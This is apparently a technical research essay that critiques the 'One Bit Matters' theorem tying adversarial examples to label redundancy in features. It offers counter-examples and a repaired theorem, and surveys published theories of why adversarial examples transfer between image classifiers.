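for a small $\delta$. The theorem is then: if $T(X)$ is a sufficient statistic for $Y$, and $f$ has adversarial examples, then $T(X)$ is not minimal, whatever $g$ is. Put the other way round, a model whose features are a minimal sufficient statistic has no adversarial examples.

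This definition is looser than the usual one. It doesn't require $x$ and $x'$ to have the same true class, or $f$ to classify $x$ correctly, so $f$ may classify $x'$ correctly. Wang, Friedland and colleagues credit the definition to Wang, Gao and Qi, who did require the true class to stay the same. Wang, Gao and Qi also gave a shorter version without that requirement, but only for an oracle that almost always assigns the same class to inputs that are close in its feature space. The 2018 definition measures distance between the raw inputs. A few dark pixels can turn a 3 into an 8 by closing its loops, so the assumption that justified the shorter version doesn't cover this case.

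The 2018 paper also describes an adversarial example as a counter-example to "the generalization assumption of a machine learner". The assumption is that for all $x$ and $x'$ there is a $\delta$ such that $\|x-x'\|\le\delta$ implies $f(x)=f(x')$. Taken literally, this holds for every classifier, because for any two different inputs one can pick a $\delta$ smaller than the distance between them. If a single $\delta$ has to work for all pairs, and inputs vary continuously, the assumption holds only for a constant classifier, because one could get from any image to any other in steps shorter than $\delta$, and no step could change the output. Knowing that a model violates this assumption therefore tells us very little about the model.

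### The proof, step by step

The proof tries to build a new feature extractor $T'$ that is also sufficient but has lower entropy than $T$. Let $A$ be the set of adversarial examples and $x_0$ an arbitrary benign input. The new extractor gives every adversarial example the features of $x_0$ and leaves all other inputs alone:

$$T'(x)=\begin{cases}T(x_0)&\text{if }x\in A,\\ T(x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

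Wang, Friedland and colleagues then assert that $g(T(x_0))\neq g(T(x'))$ for every $x'$ in $A$, which would mean that $T$ always tells $x_0$ and $x'$ apart. But the definition only guarantees that each adversarial example has *some* nearby benign input with a different output. If $x_0$ is a 3, an altered 7 that the model classifies as a 3 has the same output as $x_0$. The argument could still work, since it needs only one pair that $T$ tells apart.

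More seriously, the proof doesn't establish that $T'$ is still sufficient. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs: an ordinary 3, an ordinary 7, an altered 3 and an altered 7. Suppose also that $T$ gives each its own value, for 2 bits of entropy, and that $g$ misclassifies the altered ones. If $x_0$ is the ordinary 3, $T'$ gives the same value to three of the four inputs. Its entropy falls to 0.81 bits, less than the 1 bit needed to specify the label. $T'$ has lower entropy than $T$ partly because it no longer distinguishes all the 3s from all the 7s, so its lower entropy doesn't show that $T$ wasn't minimal.

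The next step compares the entropies. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that $T$ takes the value $t$, let $B$ be the set of all inputs outside $A$, and let $w(t)$ be the probability that $T'$ moves onto the value $t$. Then, according to the proof,

$$H(T)-H(T')=\underbrace{-\sum_{t\in T(A)}p(t)\log p(t)}_{U_1}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\in T(B)}\Big[(p(t)+w(t))\log(p(t)+w(t))-p(t)\log p(t)\Big]}_{U_2}.$$

This sum is correct only if no adversarial example shares a feature value with an ordinary input. If $T$ is coarse enough, an altered 3 might well have the same features as a 7, and the entropy can then go up. Suppose that $T$ takes the value 0 with probability 0.3 and the value 1 with probability 0.7, with adversarial examples contributing 0.2 of that 0.7. Moving them to the value 0 makes the two values equally likely, which raises the entropy from 0.88 bits to 1 bit.

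Even without any overlap, the proof gives a wrong reason for the fall in entropy. It chooses $x_0$ so that all the moved probability lands on the most common feature value, and then argues that $U_2\ge 0$ because $x\log x$ is an increasing function. It is decreasing below $1/e$, or about 0.37, and when features take many values, all of their probabilities are probably below that. For example, if two values each have probability 0.1 and we merge them, $U_2$ is about −0.13 bits. The total still comes out positive, because $U_1$ is 0.33 bits. In general, merging two whole outcomes with probabilities $a$ and $b$ lowers the entropy by

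$$(a+b)\,h\!\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right),$$

where $h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. This is positive whenever $a$ and $b$ are, so the mistake about $x\log x$ is harmless.

Finally, the proof concludes that $H(T(X))$ is strictly greater than $H(T'(X))$, but it relies on two terms shown only to be non-negative. The strict inequality requires the adversarial examples to have positive probability. If they have probability zero, $T(X)$ and $T'(X)$ are equal with probability 1, so their entropies are equal.

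### Two counter-examples

A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, but this one is false as it stands. (The counter-examples and the repair that follows them are analysis, not published results.)

Suppose the data are two equally common points on a line, $x=0$ with label 0 and $x=1$ with label 1. Let $T(x)=1$ if $x$ exceeds 0.01 and $T(x)=0$ otherwise, and let $g$ output this value unchanged. On the data, $T$ equals the label, so it has 1 bit of entropy. No sufficient statistic can have less, so the label redundancy of $T$ is zero. But $x'=0.02$ is an adversarial example for $x=0$ by any reasonable definition, since it changes the output even though it is far closer to 0 than to 1.

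A threshold of 0.5 would have made the model far more robust, with the same entropy and the same information about the label. The two extractors differ only on inputs that never occur, so no quantity computed from the data distribution alone can distinguish them. The result is the same if each data point is spread over an interval of width 0.01.

Adding attacked inputs to the distribution wouldn't rescue the theorem, because $T$ would no longer be sufficient, which the theorem requires. Suppose $x=0.02$ occasionally occurs, with label 0. Then $T$ is 1 both for this input and for $x=1$, which has the other label. Sufficiency would fail in the same way for any network whose features for an adversarial example match those of the wrong class.

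The loose definition allows a different counter-example, in which adversarial examples do have positive probability. Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let the true class be 1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let the model always output the true class. The model's features can be the class itself, which is a minimal sufficient statistic. Because 0.49 and 0.51 are close together and have different outputs, 0.51 is an adversarial example under the 2018 definition, even though the model classifies it correctly.

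### A version that holds

Restricting the theorem to pairs of inputs that actually occur and have the same label probabilities closes both gaps. Let $\pi(x)$ be the list of probabilities $\Pr(Y=y\mid X=x)$, one for each class. When features take discrete values, $T$ is sufficient if it never gives the same value to two inputs with different $\pi$.

*One Bit Matters* defines the minimal sufficient statistic as the one with the lowest entropy. Classically, a sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves that, for deterministic features, the classical definition is equivalent to keeping the least information about the input. For discrete features of finite entropy, that information is the entropy $H(T(X))$, so the two definitions agree. The minimal statistic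 merges all inputs with the same $\pi$.

The repaired theorem is that a sufficient $T$ is not minimal if some $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with positive probability, satisfy $\pi(x_1)=\pi(x_2)$ and $f(x_1)\neq f(x_2)$.

The proof starts from the fact that $g$ has only one output for each feature value, so different outputs mean that $T(x_1)\neq T(x_2)$. We can merge these two values into one. Because $T$ is sufficient, every input with the value $T(x_1)$ has label probabilities $\pi(x_1)$, and every input with the value $T(x_2)$ has label probabilities $\pi(x_2)$. These probabilities are the same, so the merged statistic is still sufficient. Both values had positive probability, so merging them lowers the entropy by the formula above, and $T$ can't have been minimal.

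This also shows that if the two values have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the label redundancy is at least $(a+b)\,h(a/(a+b))$. This bound can be tiny, for example about 0.00002 bits when $a=0.1$ and $b$ is one in a million. Wang, Friedland and colleagues claim that the theoretical minimum for an attack is one bit and promise to make this rigorous, but neither their theorem nor the repaired one implies that minimum.

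The repaired theorem is true, but it covers much less than the original claim. The proof doesn't use the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it also applies to two photographs of dogs with nothing else in common. If each input has one definite class, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share a class but have different outputs, so the model must be wrong about one of them. Since $T$ is sufficient, its value still determines the right answer, but $g$ maps that value to a wrong one. The theorem therefore concerns avoidable errors on inputs that occur in ordinary data. This includes the Boolean example, where the irrelevant bit is 1 half the time, but not the panda, because ordinary photographs don't contain a carefully computed pattern of pixel shifts.

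The nearest published result seems to be a proposition in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017). It concerns a nuisance $n$, a variable that affects the input but has nothing to do with the label, such as the lighting in a photograph. For any sufficient representation $z$ of the input $x$,

$$I(z;n)\le I(z;x)-I(x;y).$$

When the input determines the label and $z$ is a deterministic function of the input, the right-hand side equals the label redundancy, so a representation with no label redundancy is insensitive to every nuisance. This result is sound and close to what Wang, Friedland and colleagues wanted. But mutual information is an average over the data, and in the example with two points, a shift of 0.02 never occurs in the data, so the attack still works even though the bound is satisfied.

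### What a necessary condition is worth

Even if someone closed the remaining gap and proved that redundancy is necessary for every kind of adversarial example, the result would rule out adversarial examples in hardly any models, because almost every useful model has some label redundancy.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied the information bottleneck when the input determines the label. This method looks for a representation that predicts the label while keeping as little information as possible about the input. In this setting, a copy of the label is an optimal solution. It keeps all $H(Y)$ bits of information about the label and only $H(Y)$ bits about the input, the minimum needed to do so. They call such solutions trivial and uninteresting, and conclude that being optimal in this sense doesn't make a representation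 useful.

They believe that "many if not most" real classification problems are of this kind. One reason is that each input usually occurs only once in a training set, so it can't appear there under two labels. Some problems are different, for instance when human labellers disagree about an image, but the paper shows that its conclusions hold approximately if the label is nearly determined.

Networks that differ greatly in robustness can also have exactly the same label redundancy. If a layer gives each of the 60,000 MNIST training images at least slightly different features, its entropy over the training set is $\log_2 60{,}000$, or about 15.9 bits. The label accounts for 3.3 of these, and the remaining 12.6 are label redundancy. If an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one both meet this condition, they have the same label redundancy, so it can't explain why the ordinary one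 is easier to fool.

Whether the features count as redundant can also change without any change to the network. Suppose a classifier is right on all ordinary data but has adversarial examples elsewhere. If $T$ is its last hidden layer, the features are redundant. If $T$ is the whole network and $g$ returns its input unchanged, the features are the label and the redundancy is zero. Both divisions are legitimate because the theorem allows $g$ to be any function.

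Even a necessary condition that excluded more models would only rule out adversarial examples at zero redundancy. It wouldn't imply that halving a model's redundancy makes it harder to fool. Wang, Friedland and colleagues predict that more robust models will have more succinct features. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and they went on to measure entropies in trained networks, but it doesn't follow from Theorem 1.

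Showing that something produces adversarial examples requires a sufficient condition. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) attempts to give one. It identifies a broad class of problems in which no classifier can avoid adversarial examples, with limits that depend on the data's distribution and number of dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with Theorem 1. If the input determines the label, a classifier that always outputs the true class has minimal features, so Theorem 1 implies that it has no adversarial examples, but it must have some if no classifier can avoid them. Both claims can be true only if they use different definitions of "adversarial example" or never apply to the same problem.

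### When a model ignores what it should use

The theorem implies that the safest features keep just enough information to determine the label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) give reasons to doubt this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They argue that networks are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to changes that are relevant.

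They distinguish two kinds of adversarial example, using an oracle $o$ such as a human judge and a classifier $D$. Perturbation-based examples are the usual kind. In an invariance-based example, the true class changes although the classifier doesn't react:

$$o(x)\neq o(x^*),\qquad D(x)=D(x^*).$$

Their definition also covers the stricter case in which a whole layer of the network stays the same. Without a limit on the size of the change, one input can be both a perturbation-based and an invariance-based adversarial example. Suppose a network classifies an image of a 3 as a 7. The image is perturbation-based when compared with a 3 that the network gets right, and invariance-based when compared with a 7.

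To find out how much of an image a network ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that loses no information. Their "fully invertible RevNet" turns an image with $d$ values into $d$ outputs, and it can be run backwards to recover the image. The classification depends on only $C$ of the outputs, one for each class. The network's top-1 error rate on ImageNet was fairly ordinary at 29.5%, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 and 30.4% for a ResNet-18.

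They then took the class outputs from one image and the ignored outputs from another, and ran the network backwards to get a new image. By construction, the network gives the new image exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first image, but the new image looks like the second. They could combine almost any visible content with any set of class probabilities, on MNIST as well as ImageNet. A gradient search produced similar images for a standard ResNet-152, with outputs nearly identical to the first image's, so the effect doesn't depend on the unusual architecture.

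A simpler experiment shows that this can happen without any errors on ordinary data. An invertible network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions, with 100% accuracy. Yet any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the outputs that the first one didn't use, didn't have this weakness along the same path. Those outputs therefore contained the information needed to detect the change.

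These changes are often large, so most of them aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. They are still relevant to the theorem because of what Jacobsen and colleagues identify as a major cause. Let $z_s$ be the outputs that the classifier reads and $z_n$ the ones it ignores. The network as a whole loses nothing, so

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

Ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss increases only $I(y;z_s)$. Once $z_s$ predicts the label on the training data, the second term is close to zero, and the loss provides no incentive to use other evidence. A minimal sufficient statistic is the extreme case. For instance, if the background always matches the class in the training data, a model that uses only the background has minimal features, but it will fail on an aeroplane photographed in a hangar.

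Jacobsen and colleagues propose a remedy that is almost the reverse of minimality. They train an extra classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, and train the main network to make that impossible, so that the decision has to take account of all the features relevant to the class. Their guarantee assumes that the attack does not make $z_n$ more informative about the label, and does not create combinations in which $z_s$ predicts the label better once $z_n$ is known.

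Wang, Gao and Qi's framework misses this failure because it treats a classifier that uses only some of the oracle's features as robust but inaccurate. But when the data contains duplicated cues, a classifier may ignore some of them without losing accuracy. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make this failure worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks than undefended ones, and that some of these attacks stayed within the usual norm bound.

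### One model and one input at a time

Theorem 1 assumes that a single model $f$ has at least one adversarial example, and its conclusion is about that model's features. The theorem doesn't involve a second model or a second input that shares the perturbation, so even a correct proof would leave transferability and universality unexplained.

Networks can have redundant features without adversarial examples transferring between them. Suppose that every image contains an object that determines its class, plus two irrelevant corner pixels, each white in one image in a thousand and otherwise black. Network 1 gives the wrong class whenever the left corner is white, and network 2 does so whenever the right corner is. Each network's features contain the object's class and the state of one corner, so they are sufficient and redundant, and the repaired theorem applies to both networks. Turning the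 left corner white fools network 1 on nearly every image but never fools network 2, so it is a universal perturbation that doesn't transfer.

Redundancy doesn't guarantee a universal perturbation either. A third network could have a hundred irrelevant pixels in its input but use only one of them for each image, determined by which of a hundred equally common positions the object occupies. The network errs when that pixel is white. An attacker allowed to change one pixel can fool it on nearly every image by choosing the right pixel each time, but changing the same pixel in every image works on only about 1% of them.

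Deriving transfer from redundancy requires three further premises: the two models keep the same surplus information, both decision functions respond to it by giving a wrong class, and a change large enough for the source model is large enough for the target. Outside the theorem, Wang, Friedland and colleagues informally assume something like the first premise, that a second model trained on the same data will probably learn to erase the same bits. Universality instead requires that the same change push the features towards a wrong answer whichever input it is applied to. The paper gives no separate argument for this.

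A theory can also include transfer from the start. Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, define the best attack without reference to any model. If $U$ is the label, $X$ the data and $E$ a perturbation of limited average size, the attacker chooses $E$ to minimise

$$I(U;X+E).$$

Such an attack transfers by definition, because it removes label information from the input and leaves less for every model that relies on it. But in the experiments on transfer, most of the label information must still be in the image, because an adversarial example keeps its true class and people can usually still recognise it. We still need to explain why two separately trained networks so often misread it.

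## Whether shared redundancy explains transfer between models

Wang and colleagues trace the shared error to shared training data. On their view, two models that learn from the same examples will match in what they learn to ignore and in what they fail to ignore. This is plausible, but it gives good reason to expect transfer only if the things in question are duplicate cues that both models have learned. There is little reason to expect transfer if they are irrelevant inputs.

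### The bit-eraser argument

*One Bit Matters* describes a learner as removing noise, and adds an idea from the physics of computation. Copying a bit can in principle be done without using energy, but resetting it to zero always uses some. In this account, a trained model is a "bit eraser" that has learned to erase exactly the bits that don't matter for the pattern, and a successful attack is an "overflow" of this eraser.

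The explanation of transfer takes only two more sentences. Written out as premises, it is:

- A trained model erases the bits that were irrelevant in its training data.
- A second model trained on the same data will very probably learn to erase the same bits.
- What overflows the first model will therefore overflow the second.

The paper's experiments measure how many parameters a network needs to memorize adversarial examples, the entropy of inputs and features, and how accuracy changes with noise or compression. None of them measures transfer. The introduction claims that perturbations carry over to models trained on similar data "regardless how different the models are", but Papernot and colleagues had already found that most examples made on other kinds of learner did not fool their deep network.

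The paper's conclusion also changes the second premise, from the claim that the second model erases the same bits to the claim that it has learned to cope with the same *amount* of redundancy. If only the amount mattered, random noise should be an excellent attack, because it has more entropy than a computed pattern (as Wang and colleagues point out). In an appendix to *One Bit Matters*, noise with a tenth of the images' signal strength did reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 34.3%, but the tests by Szegedy and colleagues showed that noise does much less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. The argument therefore requires the second model to erase the same bits.

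### Directions that the data never use

A linear model is enough to test that version. (The two linear examples in this section are analysis, not published results.) Suppose the input has a part $s$ that varies and an $\ell$-dimensional part $u$ that is zero in every training example. The model classifies by the sign of the score $a^\top s+b^\top u$. Gradient descent leaves $b$ at its random starting value, as in the two-layer networks that Melamed and colleagues analyzed.

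Now train two models whose starting weights are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under the maximum norm, the best attack on the first model along $u$ moves each coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight (for an input in the positive class). The scores of the source and the target then fall by

$$\Delta_{\text{source}}=\epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}|b_j|\approx 0.8\,\epsilon\sigma\ell,\qquad \Delta_{\text{target}}=\epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}b'_j\,\mathrm{sign}(b_j).$$

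The target's weights $b'$ are unrelated to the signs of $b$, so the second sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\epsilon\sigma\sqrt{\ell}$. With 400 unused dimensions, the source's score falls by about 16 times that standard deviation. For half of all pairs of models, the attack pushes the target towards the right answer.

Both models in this example have failed to erase the same irrelevant input, and each is vulnerable to an attack that uses it. But the attack on one transfers to the other only by chance, because two models can both respond to an input without responding in the same direction. The second premise is therefore true here, but the conclusion is false.

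The exception is when both models start from the same weights, for instance because two companies fine-tune the same pre-trained network. The leftover weights are then identical, and the attack transfers in full. Because the weakness comes from the shared starting weights, the models would both have it even if their later training data had nothing in common.

Wang and colleagues' argument is stronger for irrelevant inputs that vary at random. In a finite training set, a random pixel will correlate slightly with the label by accident, and a model can learn that correlation. Two models trained on the same images can learn the same accidental correlations, but there is no reason to expect this of models trained on separate images. This could be part of why the smallest perturbations in the founding experiment transferred better between networks trained on the same half of MNIST than between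 networks trained on different halves. It can't explain why enlarged perturbations also caused many errors across the halves. Those errors require both networks to have learned something that is true of handwritten digits in general.

### Cues that every model learns

Duplicate cues can provide this. Suppose an input has 1,000 measurements, each equal to $+0.1$ for one class and $-0.1$ for the other, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one measurement predicts the class correctly 54% of the time, while the sign of the sum of all 1,000 does so 99.9% of the time. Any single measurement adds almost nothing to the other 999, so each one is a duplicate cue.

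An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.2, a fifth of the noise level, turns a typical input of one class into a typical input of the other. Any classifier that adds up the measurements is then wrong 99.9% of the time, whatever its starting weights and whichever sample of the data it learned from. We should therefore expect the attack to transfer between such classifiers in this example.

But redundancy also lets models rely on different cues. Suppose one model uses only the first 500 measurements and another only the last 500. Each is still right 98.7% of the time. A gradient attack on the first model doesn't change the last 500 measurements, because they don't affect that model's loss, so the attack doesn't transfer at all. With fewer duplicates, both models might have had to use the same measurements. Attacks transfer because models rely on the same cues, and redundancy alone doesn't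 guarantee that they will.

Whether two models rely on the same redundant measurements depends partly on the learning method. Gradient descent on a linear model spreads weight over all the useful measurements, whereas a decision tree uses only a few. This would fit the finding by Papernot and colleagues that adversarial examples transferred more often between logistic regression models than between decision trees.

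### The relabelled-data experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether adversarial perturbations contain real cues. They defined a feature as a function $\phi$ that assigns a number to each input. With two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, the feature is useful if

$$\mathbb E[\,y\,\phi(x)\,]>0,$$

which means that it correlates with the label on ordinary data. It is a non-robust feature if this correlation doesn't survive when an attacker can choose a small perturbation of each $x$. Each of the 1,000 measurements above is a feature of this kind.

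The experiment starts with an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and a randomly chosen class, such as "cat". The group perturbed the image slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". After they did this to the whole training set, most labels looked wrong to a human, and an image's visible content gave no useful information about its label. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

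The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. Its training data contained no cats that were correctly labelled in the usual sense, so its ability to recognise cats must have come from the perturbations.

A stricter version of the experiment assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so that every image of a dog, for example, was labelled as a horse. Relying on visible content would then lower test accuracy, because a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call them horses in the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

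This is much better evidence for shared cues than anything in *One Bit Matters*, because one network learned something true about the world from another network's perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also compared different architectures and found that those that learned more from perturbations made on a ResNet-50 were easier to fool with adversarial examples transferred from it. Unlike the bit-eraser argument, this gives a prediction about how much transfer to expect.

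The result also changes what "redundancy" has to mean. Wang and colleagues describe surplus information that is irrelevant to the label, which a model ought to erase. The features in this result predict the label, so ordinary training has no reason to suppress them. They are redundant only because the visible content of a photograph already determines its class almost completely. A model that kept only the minimum information about the label could still get that information from these features.

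### Perturbations that do not transfer

Shared cues explain the adversarial examples that transfer between models, but many adversarial examples don't. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), a published comment on the work by Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran deliberately built examples that don't transfer. His attack found perturbations that fooled one network while other networks trained for the same task still gave the right answer. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

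Nakkiran also described a task with no non-robust features, in which networks tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. Networks trained on a limited number of images, some with wrong labels, still had adversarial examples. Adversarial examples therefore seem to have at least two sources. Some use real cues that other models share, and some use accidents of one trained network. Only the first kind should transfer, so a theory that gives them all the same cause will be hard to square with the fact that some transfer and others don't.

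*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that, around a typical MNIST image, the adversarial directions that two networks share span a space of about 25 dimensions. It also found that the networks' decision boundaries were close together in most directions. This supports the idea that shared perturbations are common.

They then altered the data to make transfer fail. They added artefacts to the digits that were related to the class by an exclusive-or, so that only the combination was informative, as in the Boolean example. A quadratic classifier can use such a combination, but a linear one can't. Adversarial examples then failed to transfer between the two kinds of model, although both learned from the same images. Both models must therefore be able to use a cue for transfer to occur, even when they share training data. This would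 help to explain why transfer is weaker between different kinds of learner.

When an adversarial example transfers, the two models may still assign it different wrong classes. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) separated cases where the target model predicts the same wrong class as the source from cases where it predicts a different one, and found different mistakes even between very similar models. The usual transfer rate counts both cases, so it overstates how often two models have responded to a cue in the same way.

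On one account, non-robust features can explain both why two models make the same mistake on an adversarial example and why they make different ones. If the models use a feature in the same way, changing it leads them to the same mistake. If they use it differently, the same change can push one towards "cat" and the other towards "fox". This seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it is compatible with the same mistake, a different mistake or no mistake. To predict which will happen, one would have to measure beforehand which features each model uses.

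### Two accurate classifiers

Other researchers derive transfer from the way gradient descent trains networks, or from interference between features that share too few dimensions, rather than from redundancy. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives it without assuming anything about how the models work.

They assume instead that a smooth generator produces the data. A random vector $z$ with $d$ independent, normally distributed coordinates goes in, and an image $g(z)$ comes out. Smoothness means that a small change in $z$ makes only a small change in the image:

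$$\|g(z)-g(z')\|\le\omega(\|z-z'\|_2),$$

where $\omega$ is an increasing function that has an inverse. Take two classifiers, $f$ and $h$, that disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the generated images. Assume also that no class is too common: the share of images that $f$ assigns to any one class, plus $\delta$, is at most one half. Then the probability that an image has a perturbation of length at most $\eta$ that changes the outputs of both classifiers is at least

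$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}-2\delta.$$

Without the last term, this is their bound for fooling a single classifier. Requiring the same perturbation to work on both costs only $2\delta$.

The proof relies on a fact about normal distributions in many dimensions. If a region contains at least half of the probability, then nearly all of the remaining probability lies within a short distance of it. For a given class, such as "cat", the vectors $z$ whose images neither classifier labels a cat have at least half of the probability, by the assumption about class sizes. Most of the remaining vectors are therefore close to one of these, and because the generator is smooth, the two images are close as well. If both classifiers label the first image a cat, the difference between the images is a perturbation that changes both outputs. The $2\delta$ accounts for the images on which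 the classifiers already disagreed.

For a generator that stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, perturbations of length $2L$ fool a single classifier on at least 83% of images. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of images, perturbations of this length fool both on at least 73%. Fawzi and colleagues compare this length with the size of a typical image, which is at least about $\sqrt{d-1}$ after rescaling, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions of the generator. If $L=1$, the perturbation is up to 20% of the image's size when $d=100$, and up to 2% when $d=10{,}000$. The perturbations are therefore small relative to the image only if $d$ is large.

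Reading this as an explanation of transfer has a serious problem. The perturbed image in the proof is another image from the generator, and both classifiers classify it as something other than a cat. If both are accurate, it probably isn't a cat. The theorem would hold even for two classifiers that never make a mistake, and would then show only that pictures of cats lie close to pictures of other things. Fawzi and colleagues recognise this consequence, noting that if people are robust to small perturbations, then smooth generators with many input dimensions can't be a correct model of natural images. Like the definition in *One Bit Matters*, theirs doesn't require the true class to stay the same.

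The bound also allows much larger perturbations than real networks need to be fooled. On CIFAR-10, the single-classifier bound guarantees that a quarter of images can be misclassified after a perturbation of 10% of the image's size. For two ordinary networks, the measured figure was about 0.02%, roughly 500 times smaller. Something other than the closeness of the classes must make real networks so fragile, and the theorem doesn't cover transfer with perturbations that small.

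The guarantee is also weak for models that make many errors. Two classifiers that each have an error rate of $r$ could disagree on up to $2r$ of the images, so the guarantee disappears once $r$ reaches 25%. Adversarially trained ImageNet models often exceed that error rate on clean images, yet they are among the best sources of transferable examples.

### Models that share a blind spot

*A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023) avoids the problem of changed classes by assuming that classes are well separated. It assumes that natural images lie on a manifold $\mathcal M$, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all images, and that any two of them from different classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart. The attacker can move an image by at most $\delta\le\lambda$, where $\delta$ is now a distance rather than a rate of disagreement. A perturbation therefore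 never reaches natural images of another class.

In their "manifold attack model", each two-class classifier is a product, $f(x)=f_b(x)\,\phi(x)$, whose sign gives the class. The first factor compares the distances to the two regions that the model has learned, $A_f$ for the positive class and $B_f$ for the negative:

$$f_b(x)=\frac{d(x,B_f)-d(x,A_f)}{d(x,B_f)+d(x,A_f)}.$$

The second factor depends on how far $x$ is from the manifold:

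$$\phi(x)=\frac{\alpha\delta-d(x,\mathcal M)}{\alpha\delta+d(x,\mathcal M)},\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The factor equals 1 on the manifold, falls to zero at a distance of $\alpha\delta$, and is negative beyond that, where it reverses the classifier's prediction.

The transfer theorem states that if a natural image belongs to a region the source has learned, every adversarial example for that image transfers to the target. The perturbation is too small to change the sign of $f_b$, so if the source's answer changes, $\phi$ must have become negative. The target has the same $\phi$, so its answer changes too. The theorem holds even if the source assigns regions to the wrong classes, which Chen and Liu use to explain why attacks computed on inaccurate models can work against accurate ones.

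The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that both models have the same $\phi$. Chen and Liu prove that if each model's second factor depends on the regions that model has learned, there are conditions under which adversarial examples can't transfer. The theory doesn't explain why two models would have the same $\phi$, so it doesn't explain why they fail together. The linear example suggests that they often wouldn't have the same $\phi$, because the two models had unrelated weights in directions off the manifold, where the data never vary.

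The assumed form of $\phi$ also seems to overstate the effect of random noise. If the data vary in 30 of 784 dimensions, about 98% of the length of a random perturbation points away from the manifold. Unless $\alpha$ is very close to 1, random noise of length $\delta$ would then fool every model on nearly every image, which the noise tests by Szegedy and colleagues contradict.

Chen and Liu tested a weaker assumption, that a model's score falls as an input moves away from the surface. They trained a two-layer network on points in a flat plane within three-dimensional space, and its score did fall with distance from the plane, but a lower score doesn't necessarily reverse the model's answer. When they approximate their classifiers with ordinary ReLU networks, the guarantee similarly weakens to a limit on how confident the target can remain in its original answer. They state that this doesn't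 imply transfer.

The theory's account of why transfer fails is more useful. Let $r$ be the distance at which $\phi$ reaches zero. If the surface bends back on itself within that distance, a step away from one part may lead towards another, and some images then have no off-manifold adversarial examples. Chen and Liu define $\Delta$ as the width of a tube around the surface that doesn't run into itself, and prove that every natural image has an off-manifold adversarial example if $r<\Delta$ and the attacker can move further than $r$. They suggest that strongly curved data are one reason transfer attacks often fail. Comparing transfer rates with estimates of curvature on real data could test this.

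### Why slightly robust models are better sources

If shared cues cause transfer, an attacker should do better with a source model that relies mainly on cues which other models use too. Small amounts of adversarial training seem to produce such models. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), used ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the size of the perturbations in their training. They computed targeted attacks for 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a maximum change of 16/255 per pixel. The success rates, in per cent, were:

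| Target model | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source (trained at 0.1) | More robust source (trained at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images with captions) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The training sizes are Euclidean lengths. For convolutional targets, success peaked at a training size of 0.1 and then declined. For transformer targets, success was highest with somewhat more robust sources. For strongly robust targets, success kept increasing with the robustness of the source over the range the group plotted.

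To find out why, they compared the features the networks had learned. They altered one image until the source network's last layer before the classifier responded to it almost as it did to a second, unrelated image. They then measured the cosine similarity between a target network's responses to the two images, which should be high if both networks use the same features. With VGG-16 as the target, the average similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a slightly robust one, and 0.33 for the most robust. With ViT as the target, it rose from 0.07 to 0.21, then fell to 0.09.

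Springer and colleagues conclude that two ordinary networks may share few features, while a slightly robust network shares features with all ordinary networks. They attribute the decline to the fact that very robust networks don't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on.

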